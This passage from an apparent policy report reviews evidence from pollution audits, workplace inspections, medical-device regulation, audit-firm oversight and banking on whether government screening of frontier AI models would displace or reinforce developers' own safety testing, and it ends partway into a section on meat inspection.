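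Cymek and colleagues then tried a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, in four rounds of 80 images. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long. Some students worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks showed all 72 defects in the first three rounds but omitted five of the 24 in the fourth.

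Of these five defects, students who worked after the robot found 3.3 on average, and those who worked alone found 4.2. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 0.1 to 1.8 defects. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. The two-sided value would be about 0.06, so the evidence for a difference is only moderate.

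The two groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each board, spent about the same time on it, and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students who followed the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. If AI testers loaf this way, a count of their hours or tests will not show it.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers advertised the robot study and the visual inspection study separately, so the students who chose the robot study may have been worse inspectors to begin with. Practice may also have mattered, because by the fourth round students working alone had found dozens of defects themselves, while those working with a robot had never had to find one. A developer's staff could similarly lose their skill at finding flaws if they got used to officials doing it for them.

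The robot still made the inspection much more thorough. Students working alone found about 80 per cent of the defects. Assuming the other students left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 98 per cent, and 93 per cent in the round when the robot missed five. So displacement probably occurred, but far fewer defects went unnoticed, as with the free screen in the earlier illustration.

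The order of the checks makes these results harder to apply to AI. A developer normally tests before officials do, so the students who checked after the robot resemble the officials more than the developer. Officials who read a thorough internal report before they start testing may look less hard for problems it missed. They could guard against this by running some of their tests before they read the developer's results. The experiment applies more directly to a developer that receives a clean official result and still has its own tests to run before release.

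In at least one related experiment, people performed no worse with a partner than alone. Cymek and colleagues describe how Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) asked people to fill gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls, once alone and once with a human or robot partner. Those who worked with the robot nevertheless tended to say they had tried less hard. But nobody in this task repeated anyone else's work, and Cymek and colleagues note that people loaf more when their contributions are redundant. People also loaf more when a co-worker performs well, when the task seems to have little value and when nobody can judge each person's contribution.

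The same small group of researchers ran all these experiments, so a replication by other researchers would add a good deal. It is also unclear whether professional testers would loaf more or less than students. A tester at an AI company may care deeply about the work and fear for her job if she misses something serious. But students in a laboratory know someone is studying them, which probably makes them try harder than they would after a year of routine checks.

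### Control and certification in the laboratory

Staff might also test less because they resent a requirement that implies distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) let one person choose how much money to give another, who received double the amount. The recipient could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. Most people gave less when the recipient imposed a minimum, and when that minimum was low, recipients who left the choice free earned more on average. But Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and found losses that were usually too small to make control ineffective.

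A company is unlikely to skip tests out of hurt feelings when an accident could cost it $100 million, but its employees might respond more like the people in the experiment. For example, a tester who used to try her own odd ideas in the evenings could stop once the law required her to log a fixed list of tests. The replications suggest that such losses would be small, and the required tests might easily make up for them.

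Sellers may also have reason to prefer a certifier that makes mistakes. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ran a laboratory market where two sellers each had a product of random quality. Sellers could buy a certificate and decide whether to disclose it before setting their prices. Sellers earned more when certificates were sometimes wrong than when they were always right. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and large when it ranged from 80 to 100, and it held for most certificate fees and error rates.

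Mistakes in certificates can make similar products look different. Suppose two products both have a quality of 90. If the certificates are accurate, buyers know that the products are equally good, so the sellers can compete only on price, which drives their profits towards zero. Suppose instead that each certificate shows the true quality 80 per cent of the time and otherwise a random value between 80 and 100. If one seller gets a 95 and the other an 85, buyers who know the error rate will value the products at 94 and 86, and the seller with the 95 can charge up to 8 more than its rival.

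This is only part of the explanation. Shapiro and Vu's theory predicts that accurate certificates earn sellers more if buyers care only about average quality, but that errors can raise sellers' earnings if buyers especially dislike getting less than they expected. In the experiment, sellers also bought accurate certificates more often than was good for them, but these certificates earned them less even before the fees.

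The sellers could not improve their products, so the experiment does not test displacement. But the same arithmetic suggests that errors would weaken the incentive to improve. If every seller buys and publishes a certificate, a seller that raises its quality by 10 points will raise buyers' estimate of that quality by 10 points when certificates are accurate, but by only 6.4 on average when they are wrong as often as in the example. The AI companies that signed the White House accord will help decide what their auditors measure. If their models are about equally safe, they could all gain from a slightly unreliable audit.

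### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to design a trial with real auditors and firms, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to have an annual audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The written rules look strict. Auditors must meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, may not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

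The plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. California's SB 813 lets AI auditors charge reasonable market rates, which can be too low to pay for the tests, as they were in Gujarat.

The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a two-year reformed system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year auditors' pay also depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500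 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Engineers who visited the same plants unannounced found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with under a fifth of the engineers'. The table gives the effects of the reform, with approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

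| Outcome | Effect of the reform | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | Down 23 percentage points | 16 to 31 down |
| Pollution, all types (standard deviations) | Down 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 down |
| Same, with the most extreme 1 per cent of readings capped | Down 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.23 down |
| Water pollution only | Down 0.30 | 0.61 down to 0.01 up |
| Air pollution only | Down 0.05 | 0.16 down to 0.06 up |
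| Readings truly within the limit | Up 3 percentage points | 3 down to 8 up |

The auditors became much more honest. Under the old system, they had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The effect on pollution is less certain. For the oxygen that a plant's waste water uses up, a standard measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. But part of the average effect comes from a few very dirty plants outside the reform. Duflo and colleagues defend these plants' readings as genuine, because the plants had poor records and other samples from them were also bad.

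Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. The false reports therefore did not come from a lack of skill, and a better entrance test for auditors would not have stopped them. So California's vetting of its AI auditors may not be enough to keep them honest.

The trial does not show which part of the reform worked, because every reformed plant got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that each part depends on the others. An assigned auditor can still take a side payment if nobody repeats the readings, and repeated readings help little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired.

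The AI clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would therefore probably need to have some audits repeated, in addition to assigning the auditors. Repeating an audit is harder for AI than for pollution. An engineer can sample the same chimney again with standard equipment, but two skilled teams may attack an AI model in different ways and find different flaws, even if both are honest and diligent.

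The plants' response depended on the penalty they faced for a bad report, as in the earlier illustration. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than one case in ten when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than seven in ten when it was over ten times the limit. The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This gives reason to doubt that accurate testing under the American agreements will lead developers to test more, unless fear of bad publicity or political pressure takes the place of a fine.

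Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so plants could not have produced the result just by running cleaner on audit days. The researchers did not record whether plants measured their own emissions more often. A plant can pollute less without measuring anything, by switching on a filter it already owns, but a developer can rarely fix a flaw that nobody has found. The same pressure might therefore increase a developer's testing more than a plant's.

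### More inspections at random

During the same period, these researchers also doubled the rate of government inspection at one group of plants in Gujarat and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The plants complied only slightly more than before.

The researchers blame poor targeting. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it sends inspectors where it expects the worst pollution. Half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on their model of how plants and the regulator behave, so it is less certain than the trial's direct finding. Penalty records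 from the auditing trial also support the targeting explanation, since the regulator rarely imposes severe penalties for the offences that an extra visit to a slightly dirty plant uncovers.

This is somewhat encouraging for Britain's institute, which chooses models partly by their estimated risk. Choosing at random would probably prevent less harm, though it would make displacement much easier to measure.

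Plants did not pollute more when they were inspected twice as often, so the trial gives no sign that official checks displaced the plants' own efforts. But it is weak evidence that official testing would not displace AI developers' own testing, because officials who find flaws in a model do part of the developer's work, while pollution inspectors do none of the plant's work.

### Workplace inspections and injuries

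A workplace safety inspector is more like an AI tester, because the inspector finds hazards that the employer should have found, such as an unguarded saw. California's safety agency has randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. A review by the US Department of Labor reports that injuries fell by 9.5 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent after an inspection, but it gives no margin of error for either figure.

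The study is less of an experiment than its title implies. Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis resembled that of a clinical trial, but the department classes it as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know the full list of firms from which the agency had drawn its random list, so they chose comparison firms from the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the random list. However, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

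The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so the drop could partly reflect workers claiming for fewer of their injuries. But if workers had stopped claiming for minor injuries, the average claim would have become more expensive. The two figures together imply that it became about 18 per cent cheaper, which is more consistent with a real improvement in safety.

If the inspected employers checked less because they relied on the inspector, the reduction was not enough to cancel the benefit. But fewer injuries do not mean that employers checked more. An employer may have only put guards on the saws that the inspector pointed out, or may have started a monthly safety walk for fear of a second visit. The claims records would look the same in both cases.

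The comparison also misses any displacement caused by expecting an inspection. Employers in both groups knew that an inspector might come. If this led all of them to do less checking of their own, the two groups would still have looked alike before the inspections. The Gujarat trials have the same gap, because their comparison plants also faced audits and inspections. A developer decides how much to test before officials see its model, so expecting a screening may affect its testing more than anything that happens after the screening.

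### Measuring a firm's own testing

No trial in any industry appears to have randomly assigned outside checks to firms and then measured how much testing the firms did themselves. The field studies measured pollution, injuries and auditors' honesty, while the laboratory studies measured the effort of individuals working without a company, budget or launch date.

A government testing unit could run such a trial with AI developers. Before each release, it could toss a coin to decide whether to test the model for cyber misuse or biological misuse, tell the developer which it would test, and later compare how much testing the developer did for each danger. Five developers with four releases each would give 20 comparisons. If the gap between a developer's two kinds of testing normally varies by about 40 per cent from release to release, 20 comparisons would be enough to detect a drop of roughly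 a quarter in the developers' own testing, but probably not a drop of a tenth.

The comparison would be misleading if the developer moved staff between the two dangers. Suppose ten people work on each, and the head of testing moves two from cyber to biology because officials are covering cyber. The biology team would then have four more people than the cyber team, although the company was testing as much as before. The unit would therefore need to record the developer's total testing and leave some releases unscreened, so that it could compare the totals with and without screening.

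It would also need to measure how well people test, since the students who followed the robot probably missed more even though they spent as long on each board as the others. Researchers could train a few known flaws into a copy of the model and count how many the developer's staff find when they expect officials to check the model after them and when they don't. The company would have to agree to this, and its staff would probably search more carefully than usual if they knew that someone had planted flaws.

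## Natural experiments in other sectors

Governments seldom choose at random which firms to check, but they sometimes change who is checked for reasons unrelated to how careful the firms are. For example, an agency moves to another city and loses its examiners, or a foreign government refuses to let inspectors in. Researchers can then compare the firms affected by the change with similar firms that weren't. A few of these comparisons include a record of how much checking the firms did themselves, which the trials in Gujarat and California lacked.

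### Medical devices under lighter review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of medical device in one of three classes. The maker of a Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and the agency's approval before selling it. For Class II, the maker usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and for most Class I devices it only has to register its premises. In a survey of mostly young companies, respondents spent an average of $75 million dealing with the agency for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

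Sometimes the FDA moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which removes a screen from some products and leaves it on others. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studies two sets of these moves. The FDA moved twelve types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. In 1996 and 1998 it moved a larger number, including ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I. Makers could not easily have predicted these moves, because the decision on the lenses took about ten years and the FDA chose the 1996 group with a scoring rule whose cutoff it had not disclosed. Rogers compares the devices that moved with similar types that never moved, with types that treat similar conditions, and with types that the FDA moved only years later.

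After the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, where review is lighter, companies submitted about four new devices of each type a year instead of one, and patent applications rose by 140 to 300 per cent, depending on the comparison. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent. The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, and that effect was not statistically significant in the preferred comparison.

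Serious injuries appeared to fall after devices moved to Class I. Rogers estimates that the move reduced reports of device-related hospitalisations by 61 to 71 per cent. Companies may also have worked harder on safety. The chance that a device type had at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled, from just under 5 per cent. But patents reflect research, and nobody counted the tests that companies ran.

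Rogers attributes the improvement to the threat of lawsuits. In the early 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defeat a claim in state court on the grounds that the FDA had cleared the device, a defence unavailable to the maker of a Class I device. In the paper's model, a maker with this protection does only the safety work the agency demands, because doing more would earn it nothing. Once the device drops to Class I, an injury can cost the maker a great deal, so it may take more care than the agency used to require.

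In this case, the makers lost a liability shield along with FDA review. If the explanation is right, the FDA's clearance and the legal protection that came with it had together displaced some of the makers' own safety work. Large companies improved more than small ones, which is consistent with this explanation because a small company can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types to Class I. Most of them already lacked protection in court, and hospitalisations, deaths and recalls did not change noticeably. This is also consistent with the explanation, since devices seemed to become safer when they lost both the review and the shield, but not when they lost only the review.

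The 1990s half of that comparison is doubtful because the injury figures come from an FDA database that began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first large group of devices moved. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discussed an earlier draft, warned that the years before such a change may be a poor guide to the years after it. Before the move, each device type averaged 0.14 hospitalisation reports a year, yet the preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77 a year. A fall that large is possible only because reports rose steeply for the comparison devices. The estimate implies that, without the move, the reclassified types would have had at least twelve times as many reports as before.

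Rogers answers that serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, and that product recalls, which the FDA records separately, eventually dropped by about half. But the recall data begin only in 2000, so they cannot show that the two groups had similar recall rates before the moves, and the gap between the groups opens only about seven years after the moves. Rogers also cites the 2015 moves as a sign that makers don't stop reporting injuries just because the FDA stops reviewing their devices. That is reasonable, but it does not address Fiedler's worry about what the database started to collect in 1996.

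The legal timing is also a problem, because the Supreme Court had already weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. Devices that left Class II in 1998 therefore had less protection to lose, and their makers would have faced more lawsuits even if the FDA had kept the devices in Class II.

The results for devices moved from Class III to Class II are also less reassuring than the paper's summary, which reports no increase in severe harm. All three comparisons show about three more hospitalisations a year for each device type, and the increase is statistically significant in the preferred comparison. More patients may have been using these devices because more products were on sale, but too few of the devices could be matched to insurance claims to check.

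Even if the estimates are right, they cover established devices. On average, lighter review made older types safer and younger types more dangerous. The break-even point came about 30 years after a type first appeared for moves from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years after for moves from Class II to Class I. These figures are rough, and the second has little statistical support when Rogers uses the number of serious injuries instead of their share of all reports. A plausible reason for the pattern is that after several decades, makers know how a device fails and can write standards for it, whereas frontier AI developers are still discovering how their models fail.

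### Stents in Europe and America

For years the European Union and the United States both had official standards for stents, but the American standard was stricter. A company could sell a stent in the European Union after showing that it was safe, but had to show that the same design was also effective before selling it in the United States. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute of health economics, reports that about 85 per cent of stents on the American market had gone through a published clinical trial, compared with 20 per cent in Europe. European doctors had more stents to choose from, and got them earlier.

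Most makers did not publish a trial when the law did not require one. This does not fit the concern that official scrutiny makes firms do less of their own testing. The American requirement seems to have produced testing that would not have happened otherwise, and there was little voluntary testing for it to displace. The European figure may overstate how much testing makers would do unprompted, because a company hoping to sell in America later would have run the trial anyway.

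The gap between 85 and 20 per cent is an imperfect measure of the law's effect. Part of it comes from which stents reached each market, rather than from makers testing the same stent more, because a company could sell a weak stent in Europe and never bring it to America. Some makers may also have run trials in Europe without publishing them.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compare American and European testing requirements for stents, weighing the value of extra evidence against the cost and delay. The comparison is useful because the two regulators differed for reasons unrelated to any particular stent. Grennan and Town find signs that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American trials. In their model, American policy is indistinguishable from the best possible one, while Europe would gain from more testing. An LSE post based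 on the paper estimates that the best trials would run at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required, and warns against applying the stent results to other products.

The warning applies particularly to the buyers. Doctors can read a trial and choose a better stent, as in the calibrated stent model discussed earlier, so a company benefits from its testing. The American rule also required the company to run and pay for the trial, whereas free government testing of AI models doesn't require developers to do either.

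### Inspecting the people who check

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up in 2002 after accounting scandals, inspects the audit firms that check companies' accounts. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk, and read the working papers to see whether the auditors gathered enough evidence. They also look at how the firm pays and promotes its partners and how it monitors the quality of its work. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 clients registered with the US securities regulator, and every three years if it has fewer.

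Of the cases studied, the inspection of audit firms is the closest to a government checking a developer's testing work. The inspector reads a record of the tests without rerunning them. The main difference is that an audit firm checks somebody else's accounts, while a developer's testers check their employer's product. The evidence therefore applies most directly to private AI auditors, and to developers only when officials review how they test.

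The board is supposed to inspect foreign audit firms too, if they have clients registered in the United States, but some governments refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, uses those refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated reported profits less. The two groups did not observably differ before the inspections began.

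This comparison can show the effect of expecting an inspection, which the trials in the previous section could not. *Blind Spots*, a conference paper with the same design, likens access to the threat of inspection. An audit firm in a country that allows inspections knows that inspectors may come, even if they never do.

Countries that shut inspectors out may differ in other ways from those that let them in, and those differences could have started to matter at about the same time. The benefit appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so differences in domestic regulation are a less likely explanation. The measures of audit quality are a more serious concern. The accounting researcher Aobdia compared measures of this kind with the faults that inspectors had found in individual audits. Several tracked quality as expected, but warnings about a client's survival were associated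 with more faults, not fewer. An auditor that has done poor work may add a warning to protect itself. Aobdia also found that the public measures, even combined, predicted faults poorly.

Part of the apparent improvement may come from auditors protecting themselves from blame. A developer under official scrutiny could likewise add pages of cautions to a model's safety report without running another test, and someone counting the cautions would conclude that the scrutiny had strengthened the developer's own testing.

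### Audits that no inspector could read

The inspections could also have drawn auditors' effort away from clients whose audits the inspectors could not examine. Suppose an Indian audit firm has a software client listed in New York and a manufacturing client with no American listing. The board can inspect only the software audit. If the firm moves its best people to that audit, the manufacturer gets a worse one. An AI developer might similarly move testing staff towards whichever danger officials will check.

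Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, studied clients that, like the manufacturer, were beyond the inspectors' reach. The study compared them with similar companies in the same country whose auditors had no client under American rules, so it did not depend on countries that had barred inspectors. After inspectors examined their auditors, the income and costs that these clients recorded before any money changed hands also became more reliable by two standard measures.

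The quality of the unlisted clients' accounts measures the auditors' hours only indirectly, since the clients' own bookkeepers might have improved the accounts. But if the audit firms had shifted hours from these clients to those whose audits were inspected, the unlisted clients' accounts should have become worse. It seems more likely that the firms changed methods or training that all their audits shared. A frontier developer could respond the same way if one team used the same procedures to test for every danger, but this would be less likely if its cyber testers and biologists worked separately.

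Companies had chosen their own auditors, and an auditor with American clients is probably better to begin with. Shroff therefore used only companies that kept the same auditor throughout, and checked that their borrowing and investment had followed similar paths before the inspections. Inspectors also reached different auditors in different years, so a single national event could not easily explain the results.

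The PCAOB published its inspection reports an average of 863 days after the inspections, which helps to separate the effects of better accounts from those of greater trust in them. In an earlier draft of Shroff (2019), companies' borrowing and investment rose only after the reports were published, not when the accounts improved. The published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, finds that after an auditor got a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra outside funding worth 1.4 per cent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 per cent of assets. The effects were larger where no local regulator carried out inspections.

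A clean report can evidently be worth money, even if nobody calls it a certificate. After inspections, loan contracts also made more use of the figures in clients' accounts, which implies that lenders relied on those figures more. Nobody measured whether lenders did less checking of their own. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) studied the United States, where the new regime reached companies at different times. It found that investors began to respond more strongly to news about profits. That is also evidence of trust, but it doesn't show how hard the auditors were working.

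### Hours after a failure and after a pass

A few studies measure how hard auditors work. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia found that after inspectors faulted an audit, auditors put more effort into that client and into uninspected clients of the same office or partner. The inspected client also became more likely to change auditors, which must have added to the pressure on the auditors.

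DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors reported more faults in audits of companies' internal controls, auditors gave more clients adverse opinions on those controls, including clients that deserved them because their accounts were wrong at the time. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing extra work, though they may have been charging for the added risk of getting into trouble.

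However, Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* reports that when an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year and the hours auditors spent on it fell two years later. "They might tend to relax a little," Aobdia said. An audit that has just passed is less likely to be inspected again the next year. The auditors may also have concluded that they were doing more work than was required by the standard or profitable.

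This is the closest these studies come to showing displacement by a pass, and it comes from an industry where hours were recorded. But a fall in hours after a pass doesn't by itself show that inspection made auditors do less than they would have done without it. They may have done extra work to prepare for the inspection and then gone back to normal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team usually spends 1,000 hours on an audit, spends 1,150 when it expects inspectors, and goes back to 1,000 after it passes. Its hours have dropped by 150, but only to their usual level. Displacement would mean a drop below that level, for example to 900.

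Evidence for this kind of preparation comes from large audit firms, which inspect some of their own audits. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that teams could often predict which audits their firm would inspect. They concentrated their effort on those audits, which improved their chances of a good rating, and cut it back once they had the rating. Financial reporting improved somewhat in the year of the inspection. The firms ran these inspections themselves, but the teams had the same reason to impress inspectors as they would in a government inspection.

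The board picks risky audits rather than random ones, and a risky audit that passes may have needed unusual effort that year for reasons unrelated to the inspection. If the client had bought another company, for instance, the extra hours would have disappeared the next year even without an inspection. One-off events like this don't explain as easily why auditors also put extra effort into uninspected clients after a failure. The evidence that effort rises after a failure therefore looks somewhat stronger than the evidence that it falls after a pass.

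The American testing agreements do not give AI developers a formal pass, but a developer still learns when the government's experts have examined its model and raised no concern. If its managers then react as auditors did, the developer's testing will look excellent for the screened model but be thinner for the next one. A study that covered only the first release would show screening strengthening the developer's testing and would miss the later decline.

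The inspectors' results alone are also hard to interpret. The board's August 2026 reports on the four largest audit firms showed improvements that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) called astonishing. Auditors may have improved, or inspectors may have become less demanding, since either would reduce the number of faults found. The same two explanations would be possible if government testers started to find fewer flaws in AI models.

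### Factories that report on themselves

A factory that measures its own waste water is more like a developer testing its own model, since it is looking for faults it would rather not have. Laplante and Rilstone (1996), in *Environmental Inspections and Emissions of the Pulp and Paper Industry in Quebec*, estimated each mill's likelihood of being inspected and compared it with the mill's pollution and reporting. Where mills had faced inspections or the threat of them, pollution was about 28 per cent lower and mills reported on their own pollution more often. Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement of Pollution Control Laws*, likewise found that inspections led pulp and paper mills in the United States to report more of their own violations.

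If inspectors had displaced the mills' own monitoring, the mills would probably have sent in fewer reports. But the number of reports doesn't show how often a mill took measurements. A mill that already took readings every day might only have become more willing to send them in. The pollution figures in Quebec also came from the mills, and a mill that expected trouble might have reported cleaner water than it released. In Gujarat, auditors underreported pollution for the inspected mills.

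*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) examines a scheme that reduced penalties for American companies that found and reported their own violations of environmental law. Facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently experienced an inspection or another enforcement action, or if they were in places where the law gave companies immunity for self-reported violations.

Immunity here had the opposite effect from the one Rogers attributes to FDA clearance because these companies earned it by finding and admitting problems, so they could benefit from looking harder. The device makers earned their protection by satisfying the agency. The earlier illustration showed the same difference between protecting a company for passing an official test and protecting it for doing enough testing of its own.

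Inspectors do not choose facilities at random, so a recently inspected facility might have had more violations to disclose. The disclosures may also have had little value. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies reported under the scheme with those the government found. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and often involved missing paperwork. A company might search its files for late forms without checking its drains. For AI, it matters which flaws a developer reports, since a long list of trivial ones would look like diligence.

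### A banking district without examiners

The studies so far cover increases in inspection, but an office move in 1983 led to a decrease. The Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised savings and loan institutions (lenders that took deposits and mostly made mortgages) in Texas and some neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not go with it, and examinations became much rarer until the new office had rebuilt its team.

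Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that lenders took more risks after losing their examiners. Compared with institutions in other districts, these lenders grew faster, made more risky loans and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them later failed, at great expense. If examiners had been displacing the lenders' own caution, the lenders should have become more careful when the examiners left.

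Texas lenders in the 1980s might have taken more risks under any supervisor, because an oil boom had pushed up property prices. Oil prices collapsed only in 1986, after the examiners had been missing for some time, so the collapse cannot explain why lenders took on the extra risk, though it can explain part of why so many failed.

The owners of these institutions had a strong motive to gamble. They kept the profits if a loan went well, while deposit insurance covered much of the loss if it went badly, so depositors had little reason to watch them. A frontier developer that could do far more damage than it could pay for is in a somewhat similar position. But its testing also protects its reputation and sales, which gives it a motive for care that a lender gambling with insured deposits lacked. In addition, the study measured loans and capital rather than the lenders' internal checks, and a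 bank can review every loan carefully and still decide to make the risky ones.

### Pass marks and inspection weeks

A screen can raise effort only up to its threshold. The US government gives its Energy Star label to appliances that use less energy than a set limit. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, shows that refrigerator makers cluster their products right at the limit and charge more for labeled models than the cost of saving the energy justifies.

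The cluster shows that makers design for the label, but not whether the label raised or lowered their refrigerators' efficiency. It reinforced the makers' own efforts if the refrigerators at the limit would have used more energy without it, as some would have. But it may have displaced those efforts in other cases, if makers would have gone further to impress customers who now look only for the label. Energy use is also easy to measure and aim at, whereas an AI developer would find it harder to stop exactly at the pass mark unless officials published their tests. The developer might therefore do some extra testing to be sure of passing.

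Inspected organisations can also concentrate their effort in the period of the inspection. American hospitals get unannounced visits, each lasting about a week, from accreditors whose approval the government's Medicare programme relies on. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared Medicare patients admitted during those weeks with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03 per cent of those admitted during a visit had died, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment for the patients' condition, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower for those admitted during visits (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points lower.

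Patients could not have known about the visits, so it is unlikely that healthier ones chose those weeks. The confidence interval comes close to zero, though, and the researchers found no matching change in the mistakes they could measure, such as infections caught in hospital. They do not know what the staff did differently. Staff may have checked one another's work more carefully, or just cancelled meetings and stayed on the wards.

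Whatever caused the improvement did not last. An official who visited only during those weeks would have judged what she saw correctly but formed too good an opinion of the hospital. A government team that spends 30 days with a developer before a release could make the same mistake. Records of testing from the months before the team arrived, and from the next model after it left, would be better evidence of whether screening displaces the developer's own testing than anything the team saw during its stay.

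### Which studies measured own checking

Few of these researchers could observe the checking directly. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of audit inspectors in 20 countries, notes that most earlier studies of inspection looked at the results of audits and inferred that auditors had changed how they worked. Asking inspectors is one way to avoid relying on that inference, but they chose the job and may view it too favorably. The table counts self-reports and published trials as partial measures of firms' own checking, because a firm can test without telling anyone.

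| Study | Measures own checking? | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers, devices moved to Class I in the 1990s | No; injuries, recalls and patents on safety | Displacement by review and shield together, if the injury data are sound |
| Rogers, devices moved in 2015 | No; injuries and recalls | Neither |
| Grennan and Town | Partly; published trials | Reinforcement by a legal requirement to test |
| Lamoreaux | No; auditors' opinions and clients' accounts | Reinforcement |
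| Shroff | No; accounts, funding and investment | Reinforcement, including where inspectors could not look |
| Gipper and colleagues | No; investors' reactions | Neither |
| Aobdia | Yes; auditors' effort | Reinforcement after a failure; a fall after a pass, which may be displacement |
| DeFond and Lennox | Partly; fees, with auditors' opinions | Reinforcement after a failure |
| Aobdia and Petacchi | Yes; auditors' effort | Reinforcement before a firm's own inspection, then a return to normal |
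| Laplante and Rilstone; Helland | Partly; self-reports | Reinforcement |
| Short and Toffel | Partly; violations that firms disclosed | Reinforcement |
| Pfaff and Sanchirico | Partly; seriousness of those violations | Any reinforcement may be shallow |
| Kandrac and Schlusche | No; risky lending and failures | Reinforcement |
| Houde | No; energy use and prices | Either, up to the pass mark |
| Barnett, Olenski and Jena | No; deaths | Reinforcement for about a week |

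## Official inquiries and case histories

Most of the researchers in the previous section inferred how much checking firms did from later outcomes. American meat inspectors could watch the checking directly, because the law requires them to be in slaughterhouses during operation. In 1996 their agency described companies that had left part of their own checking to its inspectors.

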